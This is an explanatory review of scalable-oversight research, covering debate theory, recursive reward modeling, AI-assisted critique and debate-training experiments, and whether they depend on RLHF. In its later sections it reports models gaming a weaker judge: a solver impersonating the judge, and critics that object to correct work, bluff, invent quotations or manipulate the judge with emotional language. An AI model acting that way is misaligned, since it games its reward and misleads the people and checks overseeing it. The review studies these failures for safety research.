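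Researchers can now ask an off-the-shelf model to debate, judge or split up a question without collecting new human comparisons. An experiment that uses a chatbot as judge may still depend on thousands of earlier comparisons, because many of these models learned to follow instructions partly through RLHF. But the experiment would work without RLHF if supervised fine-tuning could have produced an equally good judge.

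The weakest reading is that RLHF gave researchers useful practice with labelers and reward models, and that this practice carries over to debate. But many projects with language models and paid raters, including ones with no safety purpose, would have taught some of the same lessons.

Defenders of RLHF research need to show that the later methods depend on RLHF in practice. They don't have to show that every conceivable version of debate or amplification requires it, but showing only that RLHF is useful would not make it a base for any particular method. Christiano's claim was about practice, and the designs of the two methods he singled out, debate and recursive reward modeling, support it. Cotra's claim that such strategies *tend* to build on human feedback is weaker and so easier to defend.

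### How little the judge has to read

The theory of debate is relevant to how much human judgment the method needs. Irving and colleagues based their argument on complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory different problems take. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, and compared the problems it could solve with and without debaters.

If H has to answer a question q on its own, it can handle only the problems that a fast algorithm can solve, a class called P. If a model may propose an answer x for H to check, it can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. A filled-in sudoku is the usual illustration, since checking the grid is much easier than filling it. Ordinary reinforcement learning from a judge's approval fits here: the model needs some x for which H(q, x) comes out true. With an opponent who may reply y, the model needs an x that survives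 every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The symbols mean "there is an x such that, for all y". More turns add more alternations between "there is" and "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. In this scheme, ordinary RLHF is a debate with only one move.

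Counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question it couldn't answer. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose a debater claims 169, made up of 95 below 500 and 74 above. The first figure is right, so the opponent challenges the second. The debater must split the 74 between the ranges 500 to 750 and 750 to 1,000, and at least one of these counts must be wrong too. After about ten rounds, they are arguing over a single number. The judge has only done some addition and checked whether one number is prime.

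Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. Their debaters have unlimited computing power and their judge makes no mistakes. An honest debater might also have to do an impossible amount of work to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed that last problem by designing debates that the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with no such limit.

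Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated human judgment as a black box that the judge can consult but nobody can write down as a formula. Several well-known results about checking a powerful computer's work no longer hold in this setting, but the researchers showed that a contest between two debaters can still work. Under their assumptions, the number of human judgments per debate stays constant however long the computation is. For example, a rater who checks a few sentences of a legal contract would not have to check more if the contract were longer. The main condition is that the debaters can lay out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time.

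They also describe a training process in which the debaters play against each other and predict what a person would say, using what they learned in pretraining and later in the games. Real raters answer only the judge's questions, so the number of those questions determines how much human feedback training needs. After training, debates can run without human feedback. There is no separate reward model, but the debaters' knowledge of people, much of it from pretraining, partly replaces one. Even a few questions per debate add up over 100,000 debates, so the original reason for using a reward model still applies.

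In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate and its input the judge has to read. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Their basic technique is cross-examination. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation made of s simple logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed step, one for its result and two for its inputs.

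These results are encouraging about the effort needed to judge a single debate, but they provide little evidence about how many debates it takes to train good debaters.

### Learning what the judge will accept

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that learning should be at the center of scalable oversight theory. Earlier work showed that an honest debater has a winning strategy against a known judge, but this doesn't mean training will find it. They also think an advanced AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. For example, an AI might recognize a dangerous kind of dam from thousands of examples without doing any calculation that an official could check line by line.

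In their model, a debater called the Proposer suggests a yes-or-no answer to each new question, and a Responder argues against it. The judge then announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides, only that the judge belongs to a known set of possible judges. They never see the correct answer, so they have to work it out from the judge's verdicts.

One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. It has one question and two arguments the Proposer can use. The good argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the Responder says, while the bad one leads the judge to agree with the Responder. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the Responder agrees, the judge approves. The Proposer then has no incentive to change, so the answer stays wrong forever. This happens a quarter of the time.

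The usual goal of minimizing losses in the worst case permits a lazy Responder like this one, because in the worst case the Responder faces an unbeatable argument every time and loses whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses it could have avoided. That gives it a reason to object, and the expected number of mistakes drops to at most 1.5. But this change isn't always enough. In another constructed case, opposing debaters with the revised goal still get half the answers wrong in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

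Irving and colleagues had worried about a related problem in 2018. Two debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any. If one of them started lying again, the other would lose. They hoped that the success of self-play in games would carry over to debate, but knew of no theory that predicted it would.

The 2026 paper also considers judges who make mistakes. Let d be the number of errors that the best deterministic learner can't avoid even with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are cases in which every learner makes a number of errors proportional to d × k. With d at 10, for example, 50 wrong verdicts could cause errors on the order of 500. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees correct labels apart from some noise, the added errors are roughly in line with the number of wrong labels. Cooperating debaters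 can provably keep the expected number of errors to at most 16dk.

This makes debate more dependent on learning from human judgments than the earlier theory suggested. In the 2023 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters already have a good idea of what people would say, and raters settle the disputed steps. Lechner and colleagues instead assume that the debaters have to discover how the judge decides, with only the verdicts as evidence. Training a reward model in RLHF poses much the same problem, since people's standards have to be inferred from their choices.

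However, the learners in these proofs depend on good verdicts, not on RLHF as such. They don't use a reward model, and the result about errors is a reason to be careful with one. A reward model that stands in for the judge will sometimes predict the wrong verdict, and if each wrong verdict can cause several errors, the 24,500 hours saved in the earlier example come with extra errors. Pretraining may help, because a language model that has read a lot of human argument may start with a fairly good guess about the judge and so have less to learn from each verdict. The proofs concern specially constructed sets of judges, so they don't show how much human feedback a real debater would need.

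## Experiments with task decomposition and AI-assisted judging

By late 2020, OpenAI had an RLHF system that summarized Reddit posts well, and raters could check a summary by reading a few paragraphs. The developers then turned to texts that raters had no time to read. Over the next few years, they and others tried several ways of using AI to help human judges, which ranged from reusing nearly all of RLHF to reusing very little.

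### Summarizing books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. The training books averaged over 100,000 words. For the final evaluation, labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a complete book and another hour to summarize it.

To avoid this, a simple program cut each book into about 200 pieces, and the model summarized each piece. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarize, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds. At the upper levels, labelers checked the model's work against the summaries below it, without reading the book. A set of three comparisons took them 10 to 15 minutes.

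Almost everything else came from the Reddit project. The team followed the same training procedure and hired many of the same labelers, and six of the seven authors had also worked on the earlier paper.

For the evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 over 15% of the time. On average, they were still much worse than human-written summaries. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

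Splitting the text caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. The engineering report on the dam would present the same problem. The wet ground on page 40 matters only because of what is on page 212, so a summary of the pages around page 40 might well leave it out.

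The project also compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, using a 6-billion-parameter model and the lowest-level summaries. The results bear on Christiano's claim about shared parts. Training on 5,000 example summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 examples alone. With 10,000 of each, RLHF clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 examples. Comparisons were also quicker to collect, at 1.8 minutes each versus 6.5 for an example. At those rates, the 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons took about 1,400 hours of labor, while the 20,000 examples took about 2,200.

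However, these were short passages that labelers could read for themselves. The results were less encouraging at the upper levels, where the project went beyond ordinary RLHF. Training on all levels worked no better than training only on the opening pieces of each book and the one summary that combined them. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues never found out why and could not rule out a bug. They did find that labelers agreed less with one another when working from confusing summaries, so mistakes at lower levels also made the human judgments at higher levels less reliable.

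"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes its method as a kind of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It also accepts the label recursive reward modeling, if the lower summaries are seen as help for the person judging the higher ones. The researchers would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words.

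### Pointing out flaws

A judge who can read the whole text may still miss what is wrong with a summary of it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to critique summaries of a single aspect of a text. Labelers looked for as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They also found fault with 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

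To check whether the labelers were accepting bad critiques, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so most of the additional critiques were valid.

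This project used no reinforcement learning. The critic learned by imitating human-written critiques, and the same model learned to predict whether a person would find a critique helpful. These predictions determined the order in which critiques appeared on the screen. Supervised fine-tuning was therefore enough in 2022 to produce a useful assistant for human judges, which is evidence that AI-assisted judging did not have to wait for RLHF. However, the researchers listed the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation, since InstructGPT had gained a lot from it on similar tasks.

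They had less success with comparisons, the kind of judgment that RLHF mostly uses. At first they tried to help labelers choose between two summaries, taking the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made a single labeler more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was so small that it could have been noise, and the team gave up on this version. The task may have been too easy for critiques to help much, since it took labelers only about ten minutes.

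The models were also better at telling good summaries from bad ones than people who relied on the models' critiques, and this gap didn't shrink as the models got larger. A model's critiques can help a judge only with flaws the model can describe.

### Working with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. This imitates a future in which nobody is expert enough to check the model's work, while still giving researchers a way to find out what went wrong.

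In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified test of scalable oversight at the AI company Anthropic, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Hired participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. The others came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, for which participants had only five minutes per question.

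| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Participants with the assistant, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants outperformed the assistant by cross-examining it. For the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the answers were consistent. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

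The study was small, with five people and 100 questions per condition for each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did unusually well alone. Those two scored 84% and 89% without help, higher than the remaining participants averaged with it. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be available in real oversight, though their accuracy hardly improved as they went along. Even when their weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

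The assistant in this experiment was trained with RLHF, and its reward model picked the best of 20 attempts when the assistant answered alone. RLHF made the assistant easy to talk to, but Bowman and colleagues did not test whether a model with only supervised fine-tuning would have helped as much. They also noted that RLHF tends to make a model's stated probabilities less accurate, which is a drawback when people have to decide whether to trust the assistant. The experiment did not train any model on the participants' improved answers.

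### A code critic trained with RLHF

OpenAI returned to critiques two years after the self-critique project, this time with the full RLHF procedure. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to quote lines from a program and describe what was wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass.

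CriticGPT began from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT in the study. Almost all the programs came from OpenAI's RLHF pipeline, and the contractors came from the pool that worked on ChatGPT. The reward model was trained on both old ChatGPT comparisons and new comparisons of critiques.

In a new step, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. They then ranked several critiques of the code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse, and the researchers suspected this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better. This is slightly awkward for the wider program, because people trained the critic best when they already knew the answer. The method can still work on harder tasks, but only if someone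 can insert realistic flaws that others would struggle to find.

The contractors whose code reviews were compared with CriticGPT's had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors, who weren't told which critiques came from CriticGPT, preferred its critiques 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the bugs and over 80% of the time when people had inserted them. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who checked the answer again lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques did so 6% of the time, but the answers they checked weren't limited to those CriticGPT had flagged.

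CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did. A longer critique is more likely to include both the real problem and a false one. The researchers could adjust the length, but they didn't know which trade-off would be best for training. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, they often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than contractors produced unaided.

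McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without the special training on critiques would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch inserted bugs as well as CriticGPT did. This is a rough extrapolation, and the baseline was ChatGPT, which had already been through ordinary RLHF. The estimate suggests that RLHF saved a great deal of compute in 2024, but also that larger models would eventually have reached the same level without RLHF on critiques.

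The experiment did not test whether a model trained on the judgments of people with a critic writes better code than one trained on the judgments of people without one, which is the question that matters most for oversight. The researchers considered that comparison too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged a reason it might not. Tired raters make scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if a critic always objects to the same harmless habit, raters who trust it will all make the same mistake, and the reward model will learn it.

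### Reward models that write critiques

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without explaining the score. Many newer ones, called generative reward models, write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers commonly train them with verifiable rewards, treating the human preference as the correct choice and rewarding the model when it picks the same answer.

Because there are only two answers to pick from, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came before the lucky guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct choice came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In mathematics problems, where there are many possible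 answers, a correct answer almost never came from bad reasoning. These rates depend on another model comparing each critique with a human-written one, a method the researchers checked on only 49 examples.

To fix this, they rewarded the reasons as well as the choice. A wrong choice earns nothing and a right choice earns one point, plus a bonus if the main points of the critique match those of a human critique. On a test set of human preferences, this beat training on choices alone for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Since few datasets include human critiques, they also trained another model to predict the bonus when a human critique was missing.

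In October 2026 Li, Wang and colleagues, in *EnGRICH*, replaced the single bonus with a checklist. A model trained on human critiques lists the points that a good critique should cover, and a second one marks each point as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e). The score is:

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the checklist for two dam reports has five points, and a critique gets three right, misses one and misstates one. It scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it misstated the missed point instead of omitting it, it would score 6/10, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. Using 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without, Li and colleagues improved on earlier training methods, including Wang and colleagues', on seven benchmarks.

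Both projects depend heavily on data and methods from RLHF, and they use people's reasons for preferring an answer, which the classic reward model ignores. But recursive reward modeling needs models that help people judge, whereas in these projects people help a model judge. The human preferences used for training and testing also come from tasks that people could evaluate.

The critiques could still be useful to people who read them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI outputs. But people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A critique that ends in a verdict closely resembles the kind of help that people relied on too much.

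### Training on assisted judgments

If AI help makes people better judges, the next step is to train a model on their judgments and see whether the model improves. The book project trained its model on upper-level comparisons from people who relied on model-written summaries. It had no unassisted version for comparison, which would have been impractical because labelers would have had to read every book.

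*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on preferences verified by people who were allowed to search the web and consult language models. So some reward models are already trained partly on AI-assisted human judgments. To measure what the assistance contributes, researchers would need to train two models on the same tasks, one with assisted judgments and one with unassisted judgments, and have experts compare the results. No clear example of that experiment has turned up.

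No one has convincingly demonstrated recursive reward modeling over several stages with results that keep improving. The book project had several levels, but training on the upper ones brought no gain. McAleese and colleagues described their critic as "only the first step" and did not know when a second step would make sense. Saunders and colleagues had suggested training critics of critics, and *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes a procedure for using them, in which one critique compares two answers, another compares two such critiques, and so on. That adds levels of judging, but recursive reward modeling would also need a round of training at each level.

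The nearest working example of repeated rounds comes from mathematics. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek alternated between training one model to write proofs and another to find mistakes in them. Better checking led to better proofs, which were harder to check and so gave the checker more to learn from. Adding a check on the checker greatly reduced the number of mistakes it invented, a problem CriticGPT also had. DeepSeek labeled the harder proofs by using more computing power instead of more people, so the cycle resembles recursive reward modeling without the human judge and is a form of AI feedback. It is good evidence that improving a judge and a worker in turn can succeed in a field with strict standards of correctness. No one has yet tested whether people with AI help could judge work in the same way on a subject like monetary policy.

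### Whether there was another way

Christiano and Cotra were right that researchers who tried these methods would build on RLHF. The book project and CriticGPT both reused its procedure and labelers, and CriticGPT also reused its comparison data. Starting from nothing would have been slower at OpenAI, and the book project found that RLHF used people's time more efficiently than imitation did. This supports the practical version of the stepping-stone claim, at least for the first step up from unaided judging.

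But six of the seven people who wrote the book paper had just finished an RLHF system, so it isn't surprising that they used it. Their choice is weak evidence of what a team with a different background would have needed. The self-critique project, from much the same group, got good results with supervised fine-tuning alone.

By 2025 researchers could leave out the human comparisons as well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to judge which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, with no human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products. It was better at chat and safety and worse at math and code.

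This method keeps RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning and replaces only the human feedback. It needs a pretrained model that can already predict well what people would call helpful. OpenAI's first language experiments with RLHF used GPT-2, which was far less capable, and this method would probably have failed with it.

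## Experiments with debate

Each experiment with debate raises the questions of whether debate helped the judge and whether the researchers needed RLHF to run it. Most of the early experiments did not train debaters, so they did not need RLHF.

### Early tests

The 2018 test used a toy problem and no RLHF. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. From six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though Irving and colleagues counted a win only if it beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater's six-pixel win rate was 74.4%.

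The next experiments used human debaters and reading-comprehension questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. In two studies from 2022, debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

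Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy as a comparison to debate. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, while the judge asks questions. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work, calls consultancy "the stand in for RLHF". The comparison is pessimistic, since RLHF doesn't assign models to defend wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues say it simulates a worst case, in which human feedback can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in the 2023 consultancies made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

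Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between language models can help a judge reach the right answer. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story, only the arguments and any quotations that a program had matched to the text.

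| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive, rather than training the debaters. Judges found the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive, but became less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive. This was the best early evidence that debate might withstand training pressure that would ruin a one-sided method.

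But much of the gain could come from hiding the story from the judge. An official who isn't allowed to open the dam report will learn something from any two people who quote it, whereas the official in the original example has the report but lacks the time or knowledge to check it. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues tested this difference on nine tasks, including mathematics and science questions for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the judge lacked the text. On the other tasks, the gain was small or absent. Judges who could read the text did better than they did with any debate.

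One of their results is more directly relevant to training. When a lone adviser chose which answer to defend, the judge found the adviser about equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, so rewarding a model for convincing the judge would reinforce its mistakes. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

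These experiments needed no new RLHF, but they used finished chat models. Kenton and colleagues' debaters had all gone through RLHF, partly to make them honest, which may have made them unusually bad at lying. RLHF therefore produced fluent debaters but also weakened the test, since debate is supposed to make models honest when they aren't already.

Two projects from this period did train debaters, again on questions about hidden texts. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described early work at Anthropic that used reinforcement learning for the debaters and supervised training for the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that this earlier work did not significantly increase judges' accuracy, but that its own method did increase it. That method was a form of direct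 preference optimization, an offshoot of RLHF that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. In both projects, debaters had to defend whatever answer they were given, so training could improve their arguments but not teach them to choose better answers, which was the aim of the 2018 proposal.

### When a critique helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that could see the whole problem. A model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the model argued for its chosen solution without a critic, so it was not forced to defend a wrong answer.

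They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44%.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
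| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The gains were statistically significant on three of the five pairings. On those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Letting two advisers argue for their own solutions didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains.

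On the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critique. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to separate these causes from general capability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version with added mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

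Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged on the successful pairings and made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. That first message is close to the critiques OpenAI had been giving human evaluators since 2022, and OpenAI's first critics had needed only supervised fine-tuning. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, so they couldn't tell whether rebuttals would matter during training.

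### Training a solver and its critic together

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method. They trained one model both to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems (as the solver) and to critique solutions (as the critic). A smaller model then read the problem, the solution and the critique, and judged whether the final answer was correct.

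The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and left the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged. Alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. These rewards did not depend on the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure how many solutions were correct and how accurate the judge's verdicts were.

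They compared this with two other kinds of training. In one, the solver worked without a critic, which is ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, an automatic check against the answer key replaced the judge, giving a rough upper limit. At their best, the models solved these shares of the held-out problems:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Model judge with critic | 74.7% |
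| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6).

The two-point gain is modest, and what happened after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, whereas with a critic, accuracy leveled off near its best value. Developers working on a task without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

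The lone solver had learned to write remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to impersonate either one, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

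The critic behaved worse than the solver. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more whenever the judge rejected one, and it learned to object almost regardless of whether the solution was correct. Some objections identified real gaps in the reasoning. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

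The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a dishonest critic. They think it doesn't much matter what the critic says as long as the solver's first answer improves, because users would see only that answer. This is a retreat from the 2018 hope that honesty would be the best way for both debaters to win.

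Further experiments show what the critic could and couldn't do:

- The team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and holding its replies to under fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff, even inventing quotations from the solution. When the solver could answer the critique, its accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter in training even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.
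- In another experiment, the solver's instructions told it to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but the reward for convincing the judge soon overrode the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.
- The team also asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, which is the kind of comparison RLHF usually collects from people. The solver learned to exploit these choices faster than it exploited verdicts on single solutions.

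The experiment included only three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with verifiable rewards. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because repeated attempts at the same problem aren't independent. The difference after the peak is easier to trust, since it was large and the solutions show how the judge was failing.

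### A critic that misled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but their critic did much more damage to the judge. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between the results for training without a critic and training with verifiable rewards, the same order that DeepMind found.

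Meanwhile, in the version with rebuttals, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotional language. It sometimes agreed with the solution in its first message, then attacked it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver can learn from such a judge because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so a correct attempt only needs to do better than the wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average. Too many rejections are also less harmful than too many approvals. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right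 one only withholds a reward.

Both training studies found that a critic can improve the solver, and that a critic without restrictions will learn to manipulate the judge. Their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable. DeepMind's strict word limits probably account for part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the model Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of its easier problems, so they had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, and bluster may be its best remaining strategy. Wells and colleagues also showed only one run of each kind. Adding DeepMind's word limits to their setup would help separate these explanations.

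It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by sampling many outputs and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

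In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Selection is a weaker pressure than training, and Arcadia's main analysis covered only 28 problems. The group suggests that a better critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one. If a fixed critic were enough, though, debate would hardly be a contest between two learning systems. It would amount to reinforcement learning with a better-informed judge, which is close to recursive reward modeling.

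### People as judges

None of the 2026 training experiments used human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used 507, but its debaters had no training in debate. The participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half began with a mistaken belief about their topic. The participants then either read short arguments between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy.

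Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser. The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks, because its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the arguments had merely left everyone guessing between the two answers. Its final score, 53 correct answers out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing.

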